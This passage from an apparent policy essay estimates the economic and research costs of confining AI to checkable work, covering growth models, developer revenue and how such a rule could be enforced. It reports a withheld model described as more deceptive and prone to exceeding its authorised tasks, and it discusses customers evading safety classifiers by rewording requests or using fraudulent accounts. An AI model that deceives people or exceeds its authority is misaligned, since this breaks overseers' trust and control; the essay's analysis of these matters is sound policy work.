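Suppose one developer obeys the restriction and uses AI only for checkable engineering, while its rival also lets AI choose experiments. Both start at level 1, where level measures how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. The growth rates here are assumptions to illustrate compounding, not forecasts. In both cases, the restricted developer triples its level every year. In the steady case, its rival's level quadruples every year. In the accelerating case, AI gets better at choosing experiments as it improves, so the rival's level grows by a factor of 4 in the first year, 6 in the second and 9 in the third.

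| After | Restricted developer | Rival, steady | Lag | Rival, accelerating | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 4 | 3 months | 4 | 3 months |
| 2 years | 9 | 16 | 6 months | 24 | 11 months |
| 3 years | 27 | 64 | 9 months | 216 | 23 months |

The lag is the extra time the restricted developer would need to catch up with its rival's current level. If the rival has reached level B after t years, the lag in years is

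$$\frac{\ln B}{\ln 3} - t$$

In the steady case, B reaches 64 after three years. The restricted developer takes 3.79 years to reach the same level, so it lags by about nine months. The lag grows by about three months every year even though neither developer's rate changes. In the accelerating case, the restricted developer is nearly two years behind by the end, and its rival gets eight times as much out of the same computing power.

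If AI's choice of experiments brings no speed-up, which would fit Google DeepMind's October report, both developers triple their level each year and neither falls behind. Ideas also spread through papers and departing staff. If the rival's methods reached the restricted developer this way within six months, it would stay roughly half a year behind. That would help a great deal, but it would still leave a threefold gap in the third year of the accelerating case.

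Not everyone would count a slower pace as a loss. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If every frontier developer obeyed the restriction, none would fall behind the others because of it, and the delay might be a benefit, as it is meant to be under proposed caps on using AI for AI research. The delay would still postpone whatever better AI could do for medicine or the economy, a loss that researchers try to estimate with growth models.

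### Safety research

Safety researchers could still use AI on problems where results can be scored. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time (five to seven days). Two people are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is large. Researchers could also keep using AI to look for ways to make other models misbehave, because they can verify a successful attack by repeating it.

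Many of the most important AI safety questions have no answers that can be scored. Researchers need to know whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so after release, and what a strange answer shows about its goals. They also have to decide which lines of research are worth pursuing. Confining AI to verifiable work would bar it from helping with any of this.

The restriction could therefore slow safety research more than research that makes AI more capable, which has many convenient measures, such as pretraining loss. If a share p of some kind of research is permitted work, and AI makes that work s times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

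$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

A rule meant to make AI safer could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people know about controlling it. Suppose AI makes the work it is allowed to help with four times as fast, and that it may help with 60% of capability research but only 20% of safety research. These shares are guesses. Capability research would go 1.8 times as fast as it would without AI, and safety research only 1.2 times. If AI could help equally with everything, both would go four times as fast.

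The comparison overstates the benefit of unrestricted AI, though, because it counts unchecked work as sound. An AI that judges systems safe four times as fast doesn't help if, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, nobody finds the wrong judgments before release. Some of what safety research would lose under the restriction is therefore speed it couldn't have used safely.

Researchers could recover part of the loss by turning more safety questions into problems that can be scored, as in Anthropic's experiment. But a score may not measure what they care about, and IFP notes that AI's gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones.

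A government might instead exempt safety research from the restriction. A full exemption would let AI judge whether AI is safe, where a misleading answer could do the most harm. A narrower exemption could let AI suggest hypotheses and experiments, as long as researchers test each hypothesis themselves and no developer uses an AI's conclusion to justify releasing a model.

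## How the losses add up across an economy

Adding up the losses in individual professions leaves out the losses to everyone who depends on their work. The wage-bill estimate for law and management was at most $253bn a year, under 1% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, but it doesn't include what other people lose while they wait for a lawyer's work. If a court takes a year to decide who owns a building site, the builders lose that year too. Economists have tried to include these knock-on effects in models of AI. Their estimates range from a gain of less than 1% over a decade to an economy several times larger, but nobody designed these models to measure the effect of confining AI to verifiable work.

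### Multiplying tasks by savings

The simplest method is a multiplication, which Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied to the American economy:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

Under a version of Hulten's theorem, a small fall in the cost of some tasks raises total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by about those tasks' share of output multiplied by the percentage fall in their cost. If tasks that make up 10% of output become 5% cheaper, the economy gets about 0.5% more out of the same labour and capital.

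Acemoglu first circulated the paper in 2024, and its inputs come from early evidence on language models. He counted about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, as exposed to AI, and estimated that using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early trials suggested savings of 27% on labour, or about 14.4% of total costs, since labour is only part of a task's cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over the decade.

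He then cut the forecast to 0.53%. He argued that the early trials covered tasks that are easy to learn, and that some later gains would have to come from harder ones, where the right decision depends on context and AI has no objective measure of success to learn from. The foreign ministry's negotiating memo would be a hard task. His distinction between easy and hard tasks is close to the one between checkable and uncheckable work, so his two totals are especially relevant here.

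The difference between them, 0.13 percentage points, shows how much Acemoglu marked down AI's help with hard tasks. The restriction's cost is a different figure, because it would remove whatever help was left. If AI saves a quarter as much on hard tasks as on easy ones, the 0.13 points are three-quarters of what hard tasks would have contributed without the markdown. Hard tasks would then account for 0.17 points of the higher total and 0.04 of the lower one. In a $30 trillion economy, banning AI from hard tasks would cost between $13bn and $52bn a year by the end of the decade.

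That loss is small because Acemoglu expected AI to do poorly at work with no clear measure of success. The loss would grow as AI's judgment improved.

### How the forecast has fared

It is too early to judge a ten-year forecast made in 2024, but there is some early evidence. In *Understanding AI and productivity*, the economist Chad Syverson finds that output per hour in the United States has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. Acemoglu's higher total is equivalent to less than 0.07 percentage points a year, so AI would need to account for only a tenth of that acceleration to match it.

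Nobody knows whether AI explains all, a tenth or none of the acceleration in US productivity growth. Syverson points out that the acceleration began when investment in AI was still tiny and Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often. Sectors that had adopted more AI by 2025 tended to contribute more to productivity growth than they had before, but the pattern is weak enough to be chance. Retail doesn't fit it, because productivity growth there sped up a great deal with little AI.

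National accounts may also miss gains that already exist. A firm that adopts AI has to retrain staff and redesign its processes. Accountants record this spending as a cost but don't count the resulting improvement in the firm's organisation as an asset. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. Syverson and two co-authors found that with earlier technologies the first phase could last well over a decade.

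The forecast's inputs now look less plausible than its conclusion. Its limit of 4.6% of tasks by 2034 seems low when agents can complete two-fifths of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, though firms may be slow to use them. If AI affected 15% of tasks and saved 30% of their cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 4.5%. Other economists had already objected to the inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and got a gain of 0.7 points a year, about ten times his.

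In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) consider three scenarios in which American GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. The lowest figure is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do, and the median answers implied a gain of about 8%. The scenarios cover all cognitive work, so they give the total gain but not the share that comes from forbidden work.

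### When one task holds up another

Multiplying shares by savings works badly once the savings are large, because it leaves out what happens to the tasks AI doesn't do. The company buying a rival might get its migration code in an afternoon, but the purchase would still have to wait for executives to settle the price. Economists call tasks like pricing the deal weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring model of production, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, however good its other parts were.

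How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and no amount of one can replace another entirely. If σ is 0.5, a value that keeps the arithmetic easy, output is 1 divided by the average of 1/y, where y is the amount of each task done.

Take an economy with ten equally important tasks, ten workers and no other inputs:

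1. Each task has one worker and y is 1 throughout, so output is 1.
2. AI becomes unlimited at three of the tasks. For those, 1/y falls to zero. The average over all ten tasks drops to 0.7, and output rises to 1/0.7, or 1.43.
3. The three workers whose tasks AI now does move to the other seven. Each of these now has 10/7 workers, so 1/y is 0.7 for seven tasks and zero for three. The average is 0.49, and output is 2.04.

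The same steps work for any share of tasks, s, and any σ below 1. Removing the automated tasks as bottlenecks multiplies output by $(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. Spreading all the labour over the remaining tasks multiplies it by a further $(1-s)^{-1}$. Together they give

$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} = (1-s)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

This is the most that AI could add by taking over those tasks, since no real system is unlimited at anything. Suppose AI could eventually do 60% of tasks, but only half of those had checkable outputs. With σ at 0.5, an economy that restricted AI to the checkable tasks would grow to 2.04 times its original size, and an unrestricted one would grow to 6.25 times. The first 30% of tasks adds about one times the original output, and the second 30% adds more than four times. The forbidden tasks add more because they still limit output once AI can do the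 permitted work without limit, not because they are worth more in themselves.

| σ | AI does 30% of tasks | AI does 60% of tasks | Unrestricted output as a multiple of restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.25 | 3.1 |
| 0.75 | 4.2 | 39 | 9.4 |

The loss would be smaller if AI halved the cost of a task instead of removing it. With σ at 0.5, output would then rise by 20% if AI did 30% of tasks and by 47% if it did 60%. The restricted economy would be about 18% smaller than the unrestricted one, which is still a very large loss by the standards of ordinary economic policy.

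The formula also assumes that workers can move wherever they are needed, but a programmer who loses their job can't quickly become a judge. If nobody moved, output would be 1.43 times the original in the 30% case and 2.5 times in the 60% case. The restricted economy would depend heavily on retraining, because displaced engineers would have to learn the work in law, management and research that people would still do.

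Jones and Tonetti leave out that movement and use each activity's share of GDP instead of a count of tasks. Software is about 2% of the American economy. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. Automating all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5 but by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. If software were the only permitted work, nearly all of that gain would come from forbidden work at either value. The strict version of the restriction would also permit some other work, including mathematics and mechanical checks on data, but probably not enough to change that conclusion.

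### How weak the links are

The results of these calculations depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly for AI. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 because most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values below 1, and in their model those values set an upper limit on σ. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that some estimates based on occupations exceed 1.

A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income spent on computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This suggests that computing cannot easily replace other things, because if it could, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. The blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) adds that average American income has grown by about 2% a year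 for 150 years, through electricity, antibiotics and the internet. Its author is the managing editor of the journal that published a related article by Jones.

Those machines still needed people to direct them, and AI may not. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation sooner than Jones does. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, where machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have, growth is close to 10% by 2040.

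If the optimists are right that AI would otherwise remove weak links quickly, a rule that keeps people in charge of law, management and research would itself be the main bottleneck, and would cost far more than if AI removed those links slowly.

### Tools against agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people. In Agent World, it can do any job without them and can also multiply. The two produce output as follows:

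$$Y_{\text{tool}} = K^{0.35}(A L)^{0.65} \qquad\qquad Y_{\text{agent}} = K^{0.35}\big[A\,(L + \omega N)\big]^{0.65}$$

K is physical capital, A is technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers whose labour equals one agent's. If agents added as much labour as all the human workers, output would immediately rise by 57% (a factor of 2^0.65). Agents also do research, which raises A, and the economy can keep buying computers to run more of them. Laboratories in Tool World use AI too, but only as an assistant, so the supply of people limits how much it can contribute.

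Many of the inputs are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. An agent could be worth anywhere from one to ten workers. The number of agents that a given amount of computing could support varied a thousandfold and affected the results more than any other input. The report classes this number as highly speculative.

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Tool World did slightly better in about 2% of runs, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The report gives the ratio of Agent World's GDP to Tool World's in 2045 as "nearly four", as three and, in its table of results, as 3.55.

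None of these figures describes a typical run. Average growth was 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, and over 20 years those rates compound to a ratio of only 2.1. The median rates give about 1.65. The average ratio is higher because Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger in a few runs. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 would add 1 to the average of 1,000 runs.

Sytsma also estimates that Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its lost output, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk. The figure is lower for a more cautious planner because so much of Agent World's advantage comes from those few explosive runs. Suppose an AI disaster would do harm worth 100 years of GDP. To be worthwhile, staying in Tool World would then have to cut the chance of disaster by between 1.2 and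 2.8 percentage points. Sytsma calls the threshold relatively modest, but it covers only losses up to 2045. It rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the difference in growth continues after that.

Agent World assumes that people have already made AI safe. It therefore shows what agents would be worth if they could be trusted, which is the very thing the restriction takes to be unknown. The two rules also forbid different things:

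| | Checkable work | Uncheckable work |
|---|---|---|
| **AI assists a person** | Both allow it | Tool World allows it, the restriction forbids it |
| **AI works alone** | Tool World forbids it, the restriction allows it | Both forbid it |

Claude spent 11 days formalising Fermat's Last Theorem largely on its own, which is work that Tool World rules out and the restriction permits. A minister could still ask a chatbot for a second opinion in Tool World, but not under the restriction. The restriction could therefore reduce growth by more or less than the gap of 3.8 points. If anything, Sytsma's results suggest that losing advice would reduce growth less than losing agents, because AI tools of every kind add only 0.2 points a year to growth in the model.

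### Why the answers are so far apart

| | Acemoglu | Weak-link formula, σ = 0.5 | Sytsma |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | 4.6% of tasks, 14.4% more cheaply | A chosen share of tasks, without limit | All work, at least as well as people |
| Can AI make up for scarce human work? | Hardly matters when savings are small | Only in part | Yes, everywhere |
| Period | Ten years | None | 2025 to 2045 |
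| Gain in output or productivity | 0.53% to 0.66% | 104% for 30% of tasks, 525% for 60% | 255% more than with tools, on average |

Most of the distance between Acemoglu and the weak-link formula comes from the inputs. A fuller version of the formula allows for a cost saving c that falls short of 100%:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} = \left[\,1 - s + s\,(1-c)^{1-\sigma}\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

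With Acemoglu's figures for s and c, and σ at 0.5, the formula gives a gain of 0.69%, compared with his 0.66%. Economists who accept the same theory can therefore produce estimates of AI's gains that differ a hundredfold, only because they disagree over how much work AI will do and at what cost.

Sytsma's model, by contrast, has one pool of labour, in which an agent can replace a person at anything, and no separate tasks that a law could permit or forbid. That makes it a poor guide to the restriction. If agents could make up for scarce human work everywhere, a government could ban them from strategy and law and lose little output, by moving people into those jobs and leaving the rest to agents. The ban causes large losses only if the forbidden work is a bottleneck, and the model has no such bottlenecks. Sytsma acknowledges that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if human and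 AI labour were complements.

The models also disagree about research. In Sytsma's model, the largest gains appear only when agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, and economies where they make up less than a quarter gain little. Korinek and colleagues find that AI's help with research raises output per worker by well under 1% by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical laboratory tasks limit how much AI can help. They leave out some of the feedback by which better AI speeds up AI research, so their figure is probably too low.

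The weak-link formula suits the restriction best because it represents tasks explicitly, but there is no good estimate of the share s for either verifiable or unverifiable tasks. Until someone classifies a national sample of tasks by whether AI can do them and how people could check them, any single figure for the national loss will mostly reflect a guess about s.

### What a temporary restriction would cost

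A government might adopt the restriction for a few years while researchers work on making AI trustworthy. The cost would then depend on how much of the lost growth the economy made up afterwards.

Suppose that AI's forbidden work would have added one percentage point a year to growth, and that the restriction lasts five years. Output falls 1% short in the first year, 2% in the second and 5% in the fifth. These are rough totals over 20 years, leaving out discounting and other growth:

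| After the restriction ends | Total loss, as a share of one year's GDP | In a $30 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| Output catches up at once | 15% | $4.5 trillion |
| Output catches up over five years | 25% | $7.5 trillion |
| Output stays 5% behind | 90% | $27 trillion |

The economy might catch up after the restriction ended, because developers could keep training better models in the meantime and firms would then have much stronger AI available than when it began. But firms would also have put off the retraining and reorganisation that Syverson describes, which takes years. If the restriction had also slowed AI research, through the compounding that worries developers, the models would be worse than they would have been without it.

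Sytsma gives the only direct estimate of what timing is worth. If agents can start to multiply a year earlier, the median gain is about 60% of GDP, or 5% for each month, with future output discounted at 8% a year. The middle 90% of runs range from 20% to 380%. A delay of the same length would cost the same amount.

These estimates of the cost of delay look too high. Sytsma infers that a two-year delay would cost about 1.2 times GDP, yet in the same model a cautious planner would give up agents until 2045 in exchange for the same amount. This is partly because he counts, for each year after the starting date, the whole increase in output over the year before, including growth that would have happened without agents. His method would give a cost of about 20% of GDP per year of delay even for an economy that grows by 2% a year and never has agents. Subtracting that leaves roughly 40% of GDP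 as the cost of a year's delay. Even this is the cost of delaying safe, self-multiplying agents, whereas the restriction would let agents do checkable work in the meantime.

The losses depend on when a restriction is in force as well as how long it lasts. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, almost all the divergence between the modest and extreme cases comes after 2027. A restriction that ended by then would give up fairly little in any of the scenarios, while one that ran through 2030 could be very expensive in the extreme case, where the economy is growing by 15% a year by then. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains will come only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, but that the risks may come sooner because damage to a single link can be very costly. This favours caution early, when it costs least. However, his example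 of an early risk is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, and the restriction would leave that kind of AI in use.

A calculation by Jones and Tonetti suggests that, under a lasting restriction, getting better at the permitted work would not keep an economy growing for long. They estimate that if American business had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines it already used, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. The figure rests partly on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated and when, and it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. The calculation also assumes a harsher rule than the restriction, which would let AI take on new tasks as people found ways to check them. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if people must always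 do some essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people themselves improve, which the paper assumes is 0.5% a year.

The most serious loss from delay may be to people's health, which GDP doesn't measure. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people than anything AI does for growth, and raises the possibility of several more decades of healthy life for people now alive. A patient who dies during a five-year restriction gains nothing when it ends, even if the economy later makes up the lost output. The number of such patients would depend on how much medical progress relies on AI to choose what to test.

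## Whether one developer could hold the restriction alone

A frontier developer could adopt the restriction without waiting for a law or a treaty. It would lose the business that customers bring it for forbidden work, and some customers would take their permitted work elsewhere too. If R is the developer's revenue, f is the share that comes from forbidden work and b is the share of permitted business that leaves because customers want one general product, then

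$$\text{loss} = R\,[\,f + b\,(1-f)\,]$$

Suppose R is 100, f is 0.4 and b is 0.25. The developer loses 40 from forbidden work and a quarter of the remaining 60, or 15, for a total of 55. If every rival had to obey the same rule, customers would have nowhere better to go, so b would be close to zero and the developer would lose about 40. Acting alone therefore adds about 15 to the loss.

### What customers pay for

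No major developer publishes its revenue by kind of work, so any figure for f is inferred from usage data and company filings. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted Claude conversations in the chat app and in Cowork, an agent for office work, by what they produced. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, written documents about a third, and explanations, guidance and other conversational answers about another third. By that count, most of what people get from Claude has no hard check.

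The count leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and weights a two-line answer the same as a finished app. Revenue depends more on the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) than on the number of conversations. Usage-based sales brought in 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Among work conversations, those that build apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. If all technical work used three times as many tokens per conversation as everything else, it would account for 37.5% of tokens despite making up only a sixth of conversations.

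Customers also seem to pay much less for office work than for code. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users who don't write code bring in under $75 a month each on average. By February, Claude Code alone had passed an annual revenue rate of $2.5bn (Morningstar, *How Anthropic makes money*), about 18% of the company's $14bn (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Coding's share of revenue must be higher than that, because many customers write code by connecting their own software to Claude, and The Decoder notes that coding has been moving in that direction.

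Not all coding is permitted work, though. A website that should look trustworthy has no precise specification, unlike a program that moves records between databases. The estimates below use guesses for how much revenue would survive: 85% of coding revenue and 20% of other revenue under the loose version of the restriction, and 60% and 5% under the strict one.

| Coding's share of revenue | f, loose version | f, strict version |
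|---|---|---|
| 18% (Claude Code alone) | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.51 |

An f of 0.4 is therefore reasonable for a developer that sells mostly to programmers and adopts the loose version. Under the strict version, the loss would be about 72 out of 100 if coding is 60% of revenue and b is still 0.25.

OpenAI would probably lose a larger share than Anthropic, because far more of its users are ordinary consumers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, found that only about 4% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming in mid-2025. But business customers' share of OpenAI's revenue rose above half in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of coding agents, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026).

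### Whether the company could afford it

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing to list its shares, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8bn, a rate of $67bn a year. With f at 0.4 and b at 0.25, Anthropic would lose $37bn of that annual revenue if it adopted the restriction alone, or $27bn if its rivals had to follow the same rule.

Anthropic could cover a $37bn annual shortfall for about three and a half years if its running costs stayed the same. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $132bn in June, and its income now roughly covers those costs.

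But the costs are set to rise. Franzen points out that customers can mostly leave when they like, while Anthropic's computing contracts can require it to pay for years, even for capacity it doesn't use. One equipment lease comes to $125.2bn over five years, or about $25bn a year, compared with the $30bn of revenue the company would have left. It could sublet some of the computers or use them for research, but it signed these contracts expecting to sell much more AI than the restriction would allow.

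### How many customers would leave

The least certain number in the formula is b. Nobody has seen a frontier developer withdraw from a whole kind of work, so nobody knows how many customers would stay for the work it still offered.

The company buying a smaller rival could easily use AIs from two developers. Its engineers would keep whichever AI wrote the best migration code, and its executives would ask the other developer's AI about price. If most customers did this, b would be small. Large firms already have a reason to be ready to switch developers, in case one has an outage or runs short of capacity.

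Anthropic seems to expect customers to want one product for everything. In September it began merging Cowork with its chat app, so that people can go from a simple question to a long piece of work in the same conversation. A restricted developer would have to interrupt that conversation whenever the user asked a forbidden question. Users who have to finish a job in a rival's product may start there next time.

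This autumn's sales figures don't settle whether customers are switching developers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to better models, lower prices and AI agents, and notes that Anthropic's growth slowed. This suggests that customers switched to OpenAI. But Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% in the quarter, nearly as fast as OpenAI's, so the slowdown may only mean that more new customers chose OpenAI. OpenAI's growth then stalled too, with annualized revenue of about $50bn at the end of November, the same as two months before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

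### Stopping customers from doing forbidden work

A developer that adopted the restriction would also have to impose it on its customers. The easiest way is to write it into the terms of use, but terms do little unless something else changes too.

In October 2025, OpenAI published usage policies that barred people from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. News reports then said that ChatGPT had stopped giving such advice. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, replied that the rule was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed. Earlier policies had contained a similar rule. In practice, the wording changed who was responsible if someone relied on the advice, but people still got answers.

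A developer can change the answers by training the model to refuse forbidden requests. It can also add a classifier, a separate model that reads each request or answer and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. Developers already use both methods against requests for help with weapons. Those requests are rare and have a fairly distinctive subject, but the work this restriction forbids is a large part of normal business and covers the same subjects as permitted work.

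The more basic problem is that sorting a task first requires knowing what people will rely on, and the developer sees only the request. For example, a request to recompute the spreadsheet that values the rival company, using 4% growth, is permitted arithmetic. But if the buyer asks for twenty versions with different growth rates and picks the one the AI presents most favourably, the AI has in effect chosen the growth rate, even though no single request asked it to.

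An AI can also give strategic advice in the form of code. A foreign ministry could ask for a program that ranks possible concessions by a weighted score. The program might pass every test, but if the AI chose the weights, the ranking is the AI's advice on what to concede. A program can even print a ten-page memo and pass a test that checks only whether the text appears.

A developer also could not enforce the restriction by offering only its coding product. According to Anthropic's June report, people use Claude Code to write blog posts and articles, and a typical session for this contains a single human prompt. Restricting access by profession would not work either. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so most managers seem to use Claude for something else. A developer that turned managers away would lose a great deal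 of permitted work, and programmers could still ask for advice on running a company.

Suppose, for illustration, that customers make a million requests a day, 40% of them forbidden, and that a good classifier catches 95% of the forbidden requests but wrongly blocks 5% of the permitted ones. Each day it would let through 20,000 forbidden requests and block 30,000 permitted ones. Customers could also reword blocked requests and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be about 40%. A developer could make the classifier stricter, but it would then block more permitted work and b would rise.

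Monitoring for repeated attempts would require keeping records of what customers ask, which many customers dislike. Mowshowitz lists data retention for the Claude Fable model among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter.

The developer could check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break the rule, but determined customers can get around identity checks. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through 16 million exchanges. Anthropic eventually detected them, but those companies wanted answers in bulk, and a ministry that wanted one opinion a week would be much harder to notice.

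Contracts might work better with large customers, because a firm has more to lose than an anonymous user. A bank could agree to keep a record of how it checked each output and to let auditors inspect a sample. About 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1m in the year to September, so auditing the biggest ones is feasible. But Amazon and Google resell Claude through their cloud services, so they would have to put the same terms in their own contracts.

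The most reliable method is probably to replace the chat window with a service that takes a specification written by the customer and returns only a proof or program that has passed the corresponding check, with any comments removed. The rule would then apply where the output leaves the system, as in Alice's box, and the developer wouldn't have to guess the customer's purpose. A program could still contain advice, but someone would have to write a specification that prompted it. The developer would also lose a lot of permitted work, including conversations like the one that helped Alpöge find his proof, so easier enforcement would cost it more revenue.

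### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has already faced government pressure for refusing some kinds of work. It would not let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to drop these limits or lose a $200m contract. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

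Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. According to *AI, at a Crossroads*, the administration then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it has rarely applied to an American company, and barred Pentagon contractors from using Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, with limits it described as similar. Anthropic challenged the label in court. It still listed the conflict with the administration among the risks to investors in its October filing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

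The company kept its limits and lost the contract, but its revenue still rose from $4.7bn in the first quarter to $11.6bn in the second. The contract was worth less than 2% of that second-quarter revenue. This is evidence that a developer can turn down a powerful customer and keep growing.

Anthropic's refusal is much weaker evidence that one developer could hold the restriction. It refused two uses that hardly any commercial customer wants, so f was close to zero. The Pentagon's response also shows that b can rise for reasons other than convenience. The government objected to the limits on those two uses, but it ended all its other business with Anthropic and made its contractors do the same. The restriction would deny every government help with planning and negotiation, so the developer could expect similar treatment from more governments.

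The dispute also did little to keep AI out of military work, because another supplier was ready. If OpenAI's limits do match Anthropic's in practice, Anthropic's refusal may have helped make them a norm. If OpenAI's limits are looser, the Pentagon got what it wanted from a different company.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI voluntarily gave up some sales in September. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reports that the company dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

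No law required this, and it came while OpenAI was competing hard for customers. The cost is hard to estimate. OpenAI's revenue was flat over the next two months, and EconoTimes reports that revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections. A missing model could explain part of the weak revenue, but so could competition. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

Holding back a flawed model for a few weeks is also much easier than obeying the restriction. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its authority, so the delay partly served sales as well as safety. Under the restriction, a developer would have to refuse work that its model seems to do well, for customers who are happy with the results, and would have no successor model on the way to win them back.

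### What customers could use instead

A customer refused by one developer can go to another the same day. Even if every company that sells access to a frontier model refused, the customer could still use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its maker's control.

How much worse that would be depends on how far these models lag behind the best closed ones:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
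|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American one, Amazon's Ergo | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Sebastian Raschka calculated his figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from Artificial Analysis benchmark scores. The average since January comes from Epoch AI, which puts the typical gap at 8 points on its index of general ability, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's cybersecurity estimate is from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to 3.4 months for the best open-weight model in mid-2026.

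A frontier developer that stopped giving legal advice today would therefore be withholding a capability that people could download in an open-weight model by the middle of next year. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the frontier, a law firm that switched to them would lose little for most legal work.

These benchmarks measure tasks with clear answers better than they measure judgment, so the gap on forbidden work could be larger or smaller. The gap is wider in cybersecurity than in general ability, so it does vary by field. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, although firms can rent it. Neither the gap nor the hardware cost would do much to stop a ministry or a large company.

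### Whether restraint spreads

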